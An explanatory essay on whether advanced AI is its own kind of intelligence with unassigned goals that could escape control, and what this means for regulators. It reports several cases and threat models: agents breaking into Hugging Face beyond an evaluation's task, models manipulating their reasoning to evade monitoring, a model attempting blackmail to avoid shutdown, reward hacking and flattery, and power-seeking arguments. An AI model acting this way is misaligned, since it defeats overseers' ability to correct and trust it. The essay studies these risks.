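# Whether advanced AI could develop its own type of intelligence, and what the claim means for regulators

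## The four claims inside "its own type of intelligence"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that normally requires human thought. Its best-known products today are programs that write, reason and operate computers. Some researchers say the most advanced of these programs are becoming their own type of intelligence, unlike the human kind, with goals nobody gave them, and that people may not be able to control the result. Others say AI remains a tool, and that talk of a rival intelligence misleads lawmakers. The dispute has reached legislatures, which have to vote on bills while researchers still disagree.

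A lawmaker in Washington will have heard several versions of the phrase. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, says that people are creating new beings that will soon be much smarter than their makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI an agent that can learn and decide independently, not just a tool (Digital Watch, 2026, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that AI systems now have "goals on their own".

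Members of Congress have taken up the theme. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the witnesses whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI was going to kill us, then asked for substantial federal funding for safety research, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and urged a ban on superintelligence. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

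Crane and Atkinson were talking about an outcome, and people can agree on the outcome while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Someone could share Atkinson's calm and still think that AI is an alien intelligence with goals of its own, only a containable one. Someone else could share Crane's fear because of what a perfectly obedient system might do in the wrong hands. The phrase "its own type of intelligence" runs together four separate claims, that AI is:

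1. different in kind from human intelligence;
2. general, meaning able to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones;
3. goal-directed;
4. able to get beyond human control.

### Why the claims come apart

A chess engine beats every human player by searching millions of positions a second, which no human does. It is superhuman and quite unlike us, but it cannot write a shopping list. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments set in motion at a 2023 summit, uses chess as its stock example of narrow AI. A thermostat set to nineteen degrees turns the heating up when someone opens a window. This is goal-directed behaviour in a very thin sense, though nobody thinks the thermostat is clever.

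A program doesn't have to be clever to get beyond control, either. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It had no understanding of the network or the people trying to stop it, but it spread much faster than he had intended, and administrators across the early internet had to disconnect their machines and clean them.

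Any competent adult shows that general intelligence does not require a strange kind of mind. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish "human-like" intelligence, which means thinking the way people do, from "human-level" intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do. In their account, a system could have either without the other. Some researchers are also trying to build generality without goals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe work on separating a system's ability to predict from its ability to act, which would yield AI that people could consult on a wide range of questions and that would not pursue goals.

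These cases show only that the claims are logically distinct. The claims may still be true together in practice, since a general system has far more routes to a goal than a thermostat, and human correction may be an obstacle to a system that pursues a goal. Whether generality tends to produce goals, and whether goals tend to lead to escape, are empirical questions, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the other.

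### How developers make current models

The developers of a current AI model write a training procedure, which produces the model. They don't write the model's rules directly, as a thermostat's programmer writes the rule that turns on the heating. This makes the idea that software could have goals nobody gave it less odd than it would be if all software were a list of instructions.

The model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, often with images and sound as well. A language model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would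 have given a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. Repeating this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Patterns that help with prediction accumulate in the weights without anyone entering the rules of grammar or a table of capital cities.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring process rates them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is usually called the "reward", but it is only a number. Sometimes the scores come from human preferences. For mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs correctly, so developers may specify the result and leave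 the method open. This kind of training has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it through software to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a whole computer. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model outputs a step, the software carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats with little or no human involvement until the task ends.

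Developers therefore choose the data, the scoring and the tools, and they can add filters and standing instructions afterwards, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line. When a model does something unwelcome, there is usually no faulty line to find, so they test, retrain and test again. This is what OpenAI's chief scientist means by "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). By itself, the method establishes none of the four claims, because engineers can train a chess engine in much the same way and the result is still only a chess engine.

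### What the main terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across most of them. Lawmakers already use both terms. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an "AGI Safety Act" at a House hearing on competition with China, and that a colleague there described superintelligence as an existential threat.

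Definitions of AGI vary, so the systems a bill covers would depend on which definition its drafters chose. Subasioglu and Subasioglu collect several. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people in most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead grade systems by performance and breadth, from the level of an unskilled person up to better than everyone. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to profits of more than $100 billion. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that this test has nothing to do with what a system can do. A program that only designed drugs might earn enough to pass it.

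Some definitions also combine claims that are better kept separate. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can, and adds that such a system would be highly autonomous. Accepting that definition means accepting a claim about independent action as well as one about breadth of ability. The glossary also defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, without specifying whose goals.

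Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, adjusting when circumstances change. A thermostat has very little of it. An agent has considerably more if a user tells it to find the cheapest flight arriving before noon and it tries a second website when the first one fails, but its goal still came from the user. When Tegmark and others speak of a system's own goals, a listener might take them to mean that the system chooses its own steps toward an assigned goal, which is true of any working agent. The stronger meaning is that the system pursues a goal nobody assigned.

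That stronger meaning overlaps with misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. These groups want different things, so the same act can be aligned with some and misaligned with others. For example, a model that refuses to help write a scam acts against its user's intentions but follows its developer's.

Misalignment can begin with small flaws in training, without anything like malice or much intelligence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. In another experiment, the scoring was at fault. Feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human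 evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

### Giving up control and losing it to a system

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. A program that crashes or misbehaves until someone switches it off does not qualify.

The Singapore Consensus distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the passive case, people cede control to software that does not resist them. For example, a benefits office might let software decide more and more claims while its experienced staff retire, until nobody remains who could check a decision or run the office without the software. On the scale of a society, the paper describes AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. In the active case, an AI system pursuing its own goals undermines the measures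 meant to control it, for instance by evading monitoring or copying itself to other machines.

The passive route doesn't require goal-directed AI, so someone could reject the third claim entirely and still accept the fourth. The active route requires much more. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the system must have sufficient capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Opportunity depends largely on people. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to affect the world, while an agent with access to cloud computing could start up new machines.

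Intention can also come from outside the system. A person might instruct an AI system to escape oversight, either out of malice or because they believe machines should be free of it. Everyone else would then have lost control of the system, even though it was still following instructions.

### Regulating by use and by capability

Risk-based regulation sets duties in proportion to the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, so few duties apply to a spam filter and many apply to a system that helps run a power grid. Regulators can base those duties on what an AI system is used for (a use-based rule) or on what a model can do, whatever its use (a capability-based rule). For example, if the same general model helps students with essays and ranks job applicants, a rule about hiring software applies only to the ranking. A rule about models that can break into computer networks unaided applies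 to any model with that ability, and can apply before anyone has used the model. The European Union's AI Act includes a capability-based rule, which ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Other statutes and bills use other criteria.

None of the four claims requires AI to be conscious, though Hinton's word "beings" may suggest that advanced AI could feel or experience something. Researchers can define even deception without reference to consciousness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others as deceptive, and they state that they assume nothing about subjective experience in their definitions.

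People in the dispute accept different combinations of the four claims and fall roughly into three camps. Some hold that AI is already a different kind of intelligence. Others hold that sufficiently capable AI will acquire goals of its own and escape human control, whether or not it thinks as people do. The third camp holds that AI remains a tool under human direction, however capable it becomes.

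## The view that AI is already a different kind of intelligence

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opens *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, by recalling the day in mid-2023 when his team saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. Pachocki sees systems that outsiders don't, but he also has a stake in people believing that his company's products are powerful. That stake is a weaker reason to doubt him than it might be, because he uses the essay to ask for limits on his company's work.

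### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki starts from training, which produces a system that works with abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour. Because nobody designed the system's inner workings, researchers study them much as neuroscientists study a brain, identifying small mechanisms but unable to describe the whole. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He says the results also get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

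The next step in the argument is that the resulting intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence. Current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. A program can check whether code runs, but scoring whether advice was wise is much harder. A person who can do research-level mathematics can usually be trusted to read a contract carefully, but a model that can do the same mathematics may not be. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls AI "strange intelligence" because of this sort of unevenness. Pachocki says that as models pass people on more and more measures, it becomes harder to know how capable they are.

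Third, AI can be very useful or very dangerous if it exceeds enough human abilities, even if it doesn't exceed all of them. For example, a model that could break into most computer networks could lock a hospital's records even if it couldn't plan a simple event. If Pachocki is right about this, a law that applies only once AI reaches human level across the board could take effect too late.

Finally, Pachocki argues that we can't assume a system with such a different origin will extend principles the way people do. Someone who learns not to read other people's letters, for example, will usually see without being told that the rule covers email too. He separates goal alignment, whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when instructions conflict or the situation is new. He wants models to keep human values whether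 or not they believe anyone is supervising them. This is a demanding standard because models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

His example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people to gain access, but they took other actions that were well outside the task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. This is good evidence that the values didn't carry over, but weaker evidence that the failure was unhuman, since people also often follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose.

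Pachocki thinks both of the main training remedies are fragile. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but how well this works depends on how many situations the training covers. They can also build on the well-behaved patterns a model picks up from its original training data, but later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to bend its apparently good reasoning to suit the goal. OpenAI's main check has been to read the reasoning that models write out before answering. He says this is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing anything down.

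He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He asks laboratories to slow down voluntarily until they have common safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues. He wants companies' existing safety commitments to become widely mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He asks governments to make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

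These requests fit awkwardly with OpenAI's own research. Pachocki writes that the company focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also says that greatly accelerating such research may not be the right collective choice. He says OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary, but he doesn't think one company's restraint would be enough.

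### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton argues that AI is already a different kind of intelligence because copies of a neural network can share what they learn much faster than people can. He told RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that this difference struck him in early 2023, while he was trying to make AI use less energy. In his example, 10,000 people who each learn something different have a hard time sharing it all, because each has to teach the others, but if 10,000 copies of one neural network each study a different part of the internet, every copy can know almost at once what all of them learned.

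This works because the copies are identical. Each one processes its own share of the data and calculates how much every weight in the network should change. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy. With two copies, if one calculates that a particular weight should rise by 0.04 and the other that it should fall by 0.02, both raise it by 0.01. Two people can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so the strength of a connection in one brain would be meaningless in the other.

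The abstract of CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) describes an alternative to digital computers, a low-power analog machine that exploits the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does. Hinton calls such computation "mortal" because what the machine has learned is lost when its hardware fails. Another machine could acquire that knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, which is slow. Digital computers need far more energy and precise manufacturing, but the same model can run on any number of them, so Hinton (2023) describes it as immortal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

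In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their changes. By those figures, one round of averaging transfers at least as much data as ten billion sentences.

That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since it counts the bits sent and not how much anyone learns from them. A short sentence can tell an expert a great deal. The pooling also happens during training. Once a model is in public use, its weights normally stay fixed, so a copy that helps a plumber in Leeds does not automatically improve the copy that later helps a plumber in Lima. The developer would have to collect the conversations and train on them. Still, no animal can pool learning in anything like this way, and I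 do not expect better schooling to close the gap.

Hinton has called the result "alien". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI. But he doesn't think models are alien in every respect. In PoliticsHome's *AI may soon outsmart humans* (2024), an article for British legislators, he wrote that language models understand sentences "in much the same way as we do". For instance, a model uses the words near the fragment "may" to determine whether it is a month, a name or a verb, and Hinton thinks our brains probably do something similar. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he even speaks of "other beings like us". The two descriptions are compatible if models resemble people in how they understand a sentence but differ in how they store and share what they know.

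### What shaped animals and what shaped language models

In his November 2025 post *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asks what each kind of intelligence had to be good at. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, and natural selection left them with fear, anger, and drives for status, dominance and reproduction. Many also had to manage allies and rivals. An animal that failed badly at any one essential task died, which pushed animals toward general competence.

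Language models came under quite different pressures. They first had to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning then favoured whatever earned a high score, including guessing how a task would be scored. Companies also test versions on many users and keep the ones people return to, which favours flattery. Failing at a simple task is not fatal to a model, so its abilities can be much more uneven than an animal's. Karpathy's example is that models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry".

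If Karpathy's account is right, we should expect language models to flatter users and game tests sooner than they show rage or territorial behaviour. The experiment in which human feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate fits this prediction well. But the account is an untested theory from a blog post, and the contrast between models and animals may not last. In an interview that Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy described models as "a different kind of intelligence" but thought developers could make them somewhat more like animals. For example, training many agents to compete with one another would bring back some of the pressures he lists for animals.

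### Three meanings of "alien"

People who agree that AI is alien may not agree on much else. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, sort out several uses of the word before proposing a stronger one of their own. ("Xeno" comes from the Greek for "foreign", and interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.) They take Pachocki to be talking about both where the intelligence comes from and what it is good at. These are worth separating, which leaves three meanings that bear on whether AI is different in kind:

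- **Different mechanisms.** A model reaches its outputs by other means than a brain does. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it doesn't settle much. A jet and a goose fly by different means, and engineers understand the jet better than the goose.
- **A different profile of abilities.** A model is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, in combinations no person shows. This is the meaning that matters most to Pachocki's argument, and it makes human exams a poor guide to what a model can do.
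- **Concepts that people could not grasp.** A model sorts the world by distinctions for which humans have no adequate idea. This is the proposal that Pierucci and colleagues make, and nobody has yet shown it to be true.

The word "alien" is also used for goals, which belong to the claim about goal-directedness, and for scientific ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they see them. A strange new proof that mathematicians can check is alien only in that last, mild sense.

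One of their hypothetical examples shows what the strongest meaning would involve. Suppose researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when a model read a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoided its expected ending, or a legal exception that changed how a rule applied. "Expectation violation" would roughly describe these cases, but it might only be the nearest human phrase for something more exact that the model was tracking.

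Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. Every way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups is a distinction the network could in principle draw. A toy network with ten on/off units has 1,024 states, and so 2^1024 possible distinctions, a number with more than 300 digits. If the number of states is infinite, as in the usual mathematical idealisation, there are more distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no description at all. Real networks have finitely many states, so one could describe any distinction by listing the states on one side of it, but the list would be impractically long.

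I don't think the count is strong evidence for their view, and they are careful about what they infer from it. They acknowledge that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that a model may use none of the ones we can't describe. A human brain also has vastly more possible states than anyone could describe, but we don't conclude from this that other people think in concepts we could never grasp.

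The experiments they propose would be more informative. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs reliably, check that altering it changes the model's behaviour, and then see whether every attempt to name it fails. A pattern could pass the first two tests and still turn out to be an ordinary human concept.

### How familiar the inside of a model looks

The obvious objection to calling AI "alien" is that language models learn mostly from people. Karpathy concedes that they are still rooted in human material, which is why he prefers to call them ghosts. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human categories for the same reason, and they review plenty of evidence for it. One group of researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.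 Another group found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, roughly as a schoolteacher might draw them, and use the circle to do calendar arithmetic.

Researchers can now also translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one method, a system describes the activity in words, and researchers then test how closely it can be reconstructed from the description alone. A closer match means the description kept more of the information. If models worked mainly in concepts that humans lack, we should expect these descriptions to lose much of it.

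People still cannot fully explain what a model does. Pachocki says that no description people can fully understand captures a model's overall action. Some translation methods cover only part of the activity inside a model. One of them, which Pierucci and colleagues also review, picks out activity that makes particular words more likely later in the model's output, so it can miss other activity.

People who believe AI is an alien mind can cite what nobody can yet explain about it, and sceptics can cite what has been translated into human terms, but neither is decisive. Pierucci and colleagues warn that researchers mostly search for concepts they can already name, so the familiar concepts they find are a biased sample. A fluent translation might leave out the part that has no words. But whatever it leaves out could be noise or ordinary detail that would take too many words to describe, rather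 than an alien concept.

The difficulty of explaining a model is also weak evidence that its intelligence is a different kind from ours. Hinton points out in his article for legislators that about a trillion learned weights determine how a model interprets a sentence, so there will never be a simple explanation of why it interprets a given sentence as it does. He says much the same of the brain, so a system can be too complicated to explain fully without being foreign to us. Whether or not AI is a different kind of intelligence, a statute that required developers to explain fully how a model reached each output would demand something that nobody can currently do.

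### Why difference alone does not mean danger

Even if AI is different in kind in any of the three senses, it doesn't follow that it has goals of its own. One could accept everything Hinton says about copying and pooling and still hold that the copies have no such goals. Ali Hossaini, of King's College London, argues that agency and high intelligence are independent. In his view, bacteria, slime moulds and insects had robust agency long before evolution produced anything like thought, while current AI systems pursue only goals that people assign to them.

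Hinton adds another premise to argue that AI is dangerous. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's view that AI systems mainly try to achieve the goals people give them and may derive harmful subgoals along the way. If that reasoning is sound, it applies equally to a machine that thinks exactly as we do. Pachocki also goes beyond his argument about origins when he predicts that some agents "will be pursuing their own objectives".

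We trust strangers partly because we assume they share our basic reactions. He gives reasons not to assume the same of a machine without evidence. This supports testing machines, but we can't infer the results from his argument.

Being different could make AI safer in some respects. In an abstract that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Hinton suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. He adds that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, humans would be unlikely to stop it. Karpathy's account gives similarly limited reassurance, since it traces animthe drives of animals for power and dominance to natural selection, which language models did not go through.

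AI's resemblance to humans can itself be dangerous. One of the behaviours that most worried Hinton in 2025 was a language model's attempt, in a test scenario, to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. Nobody had trained it to do that. Hinton said it had picked up the tactic from text on the internet, nearly all of it written by people.

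## The view that capable AI will acquire its own goals and escape control

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the core of this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), more than a decade before chatbots became popular. He argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm unless its designers took great care, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal.

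Other writers have since filled in the steps on either side of Omohundro's. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers train AI systems by rewarding success at hard tasks.
2. Success at hard tasks favours systems that pursue goals.
3. The goals a system learns may not be the ones its developers intended.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to keep operating and to gain resources.
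5. A capable enough system could act on those reasons even if people tried to stop it.

The first premise only describes how developers train reasoning models and agents, and hardly anyone disputes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue strongly for the second and third. Their book concludes that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The fourth premise is Omohundro's, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a general thesis. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is most useful on the fifth because it separates the conditions a system would have to meet before it could escape.

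### Whether hard tasks produce goals

When Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that its behaviour is strongly goal-directed, whether or not it has any feelings, as they explain in *Resources for Chapter 3* on their book's website. In this sense, the chess program Stockfish wants to win. MIRI's *The Problem* uses it as an example because no move by its opponent will make it play less strongly, though it will drop any particular plan as soon as that plan stops working.

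Long tasks in an unpredictable world seem to require a fixed target and flexible plans. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might find a drug for Alzheimer's disease through good intuitions about molecules alone, but that curing ageing would more likely require a system to work out what it needed to know, run its own experiments and persist when they failed. They admit they don't know which diseases would require which kind of system. In *The Road to Wanting*, they argue that evolution offers a precedent, because many animals survived better with general strategies for pursuing outcomes, which worked against a wider range of obstacles.

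The best objection is that a system can be skilled without pursuing any goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine couldn't play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. The research mentioned earlier on AI that predicts without acting aims to build roughly this kind of system. Such a system could suggest the next experiment on ageing and leave scientists to decide whether to run it.

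MIRI's reply rests partly on commercial incentives. Customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that describes it, and the leading companies are openly trying to build the first kind. This makes the second premise more convincing as a forecast of what companies will build than as a law about intelligence.

Even so, the forecast is not enough for the argument, which requires goals that persist from one task to the next and that nobody assigned. An agent that keeps trying until it has booked a flight has that goal only until the task ends, and Stockfish does nothing to arrange its next game. Whether training on longer and harder tasks produces persistent, unassigned goals is an open empirical question.

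### Whether competence requires one coherent goal

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which scores every possible outcome on a single scale. An agent that always maximises this score will give up anything the score leaves out if doing so raises the score slightly. Many examples in this literature therefore involve a machine that turns the planet into paperclips.

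A single scale can include many values, though. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent could weigh all of these and still be perfectly coherent. The paperclip machine is dangerous because its scale counts only paperclips.

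People also solve hard problems without having very coherent goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use human beings as their main evidence that tenacious pursuit of goals solves hard problems. But by their own account, evolution gave us a jumble of separate desires, such as for hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends, rather than a single drive to have descendants. They also credit institutions with much of humanity's scientific progress, and an institution such as a university probably does not have one coherent goal either.

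So competence up to the human level doesn't require one coherent goal. Whether competence far beyond that level requires one is unknown. The argument can hold even without a single goal, since if a system had twenty goals, being switched off might interfere with most of them. However, one of the twenty could be to leave people in charge, and it could outweigh the rest. A lot then depends on which goals training produces and how strong each one is.

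### How a system can learn the wrong goal

Goal misspecification happens when developers reward the wrong thing, so that a system can do very well by the measure it was given without producing the result they wanted. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers scored it on how few dry tomato plants were visible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. He also quotes a hypothetical case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials.

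Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when developers reward exactly what they want. The system learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. The standard example is the agent mentioned earlier that ran to the coin's old location. In its game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that the agent had learned "move right" rather than "get the coin". Both goals earned the same reward during training, so the scores could not show which one the agent had learned.

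A success rate can hide this kind of mistake. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the coin in 59% of test levels. A simple baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was even partly looking for coins. The paper suggests that it may have beaten the baseline only by being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

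"Move right" may not count as a goal at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin. An agent like that has a habit that was rewarded in training, but no plan that it would defend against interference.

The failure was also easy to fix. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. The developers of a general-purpose system would have to guess which of the many coincidences in its training will not hold later.

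Thorstad accepts that both kinds of error occur but doubts that they will become catastrophic. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, whereas a language model learns from text on nearly every subject and can explain why Russell's cancer plan would be monstrous. When he put the plan to GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. This is true, since people can know the law and still break it. But it shows only that Thorstad's evidence is inconclusive, and gives no reason to think that the values are missing.

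Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution to argue that AI will acquire its own goals. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but it produced creatures that like sweet food and invented birth control. A taste for sugar was a good guide to nutrition until people could manufacture sweets. They argue that training similarly gives AI systems rough substitutes for the intended goal, and that these lead to the intended behavior only until the systems become capable enough to satisfy the substitutes directly.

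Critics say that natural selection is a poor analogy for AI training. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that evolution could shape human minds only indirectly, through a genome that sets up how a brain learns, while developers adjust the whole AI system directly. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to breeding. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can keep selecting until the puppies come out gentle, but nobody was selecting early humans with a result in mind. MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them.

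The breeding comparison seems the closer of the two, because developers watch what they are producing and correct it. But a breeder who sees only how a dog behaves in the yard may still be wrong about how it will behave elsewhere. Experiments have shown that the third premise is true of small systems. MIRI's much stronger version, that superintelligent AI is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, remains an unproven prediction.

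### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. On this view, a machine would not necessarily work out for itself what is worth doing, however intelligent it was.

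The usual objection is that a very intelligent being would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. Bostrom replies that it might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths, or have stronger desires that override them. The thesis is plausible, but it is weaker than people on either side sometimes assume. Bostrom notes that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and it leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine any particular goal. A sand-counting superintelligence could be possible in principle and still be unlikely to result from a real training run.

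Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future, for example, can usually do more to achieve it if the agent survives. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that there really were 32, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it valued.

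Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word makes them sound too much like urges, since most people have good reasons to file a tax return but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. He also lists exceptions to these tendencies. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Extra resources may not be worth the trouble for an agent that lacks easy ways to acquire or use them, or that has equally powerful rivals.

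Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it would pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Some people reply that pursuing wealth and power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. But Gallow points out that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know something about the machine's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of assuming that.

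### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Turner and colleagues' model has a finite number of situations, or states, each with a fixed reward, and an agent that always makes the best possible choices. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

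Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best for the agent, shutdown is the best choice in one case in four. In the other three cases, the agent can reach the best outcome only by staying on. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, shutdown would be the best choice in one case in a hundred. The agent doesn't need to fear death for this to be true, because the result comes from counting the outcomes.

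Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If one choice leads to a copy of everything another offers, and possibly more, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favour the first choice as favour the second. They define power as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome in the example is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, "off" is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of A, B and C is worth 3/4 on average. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it best to avoid dying immediately, including rewards that look nothing like the game's real scoring.

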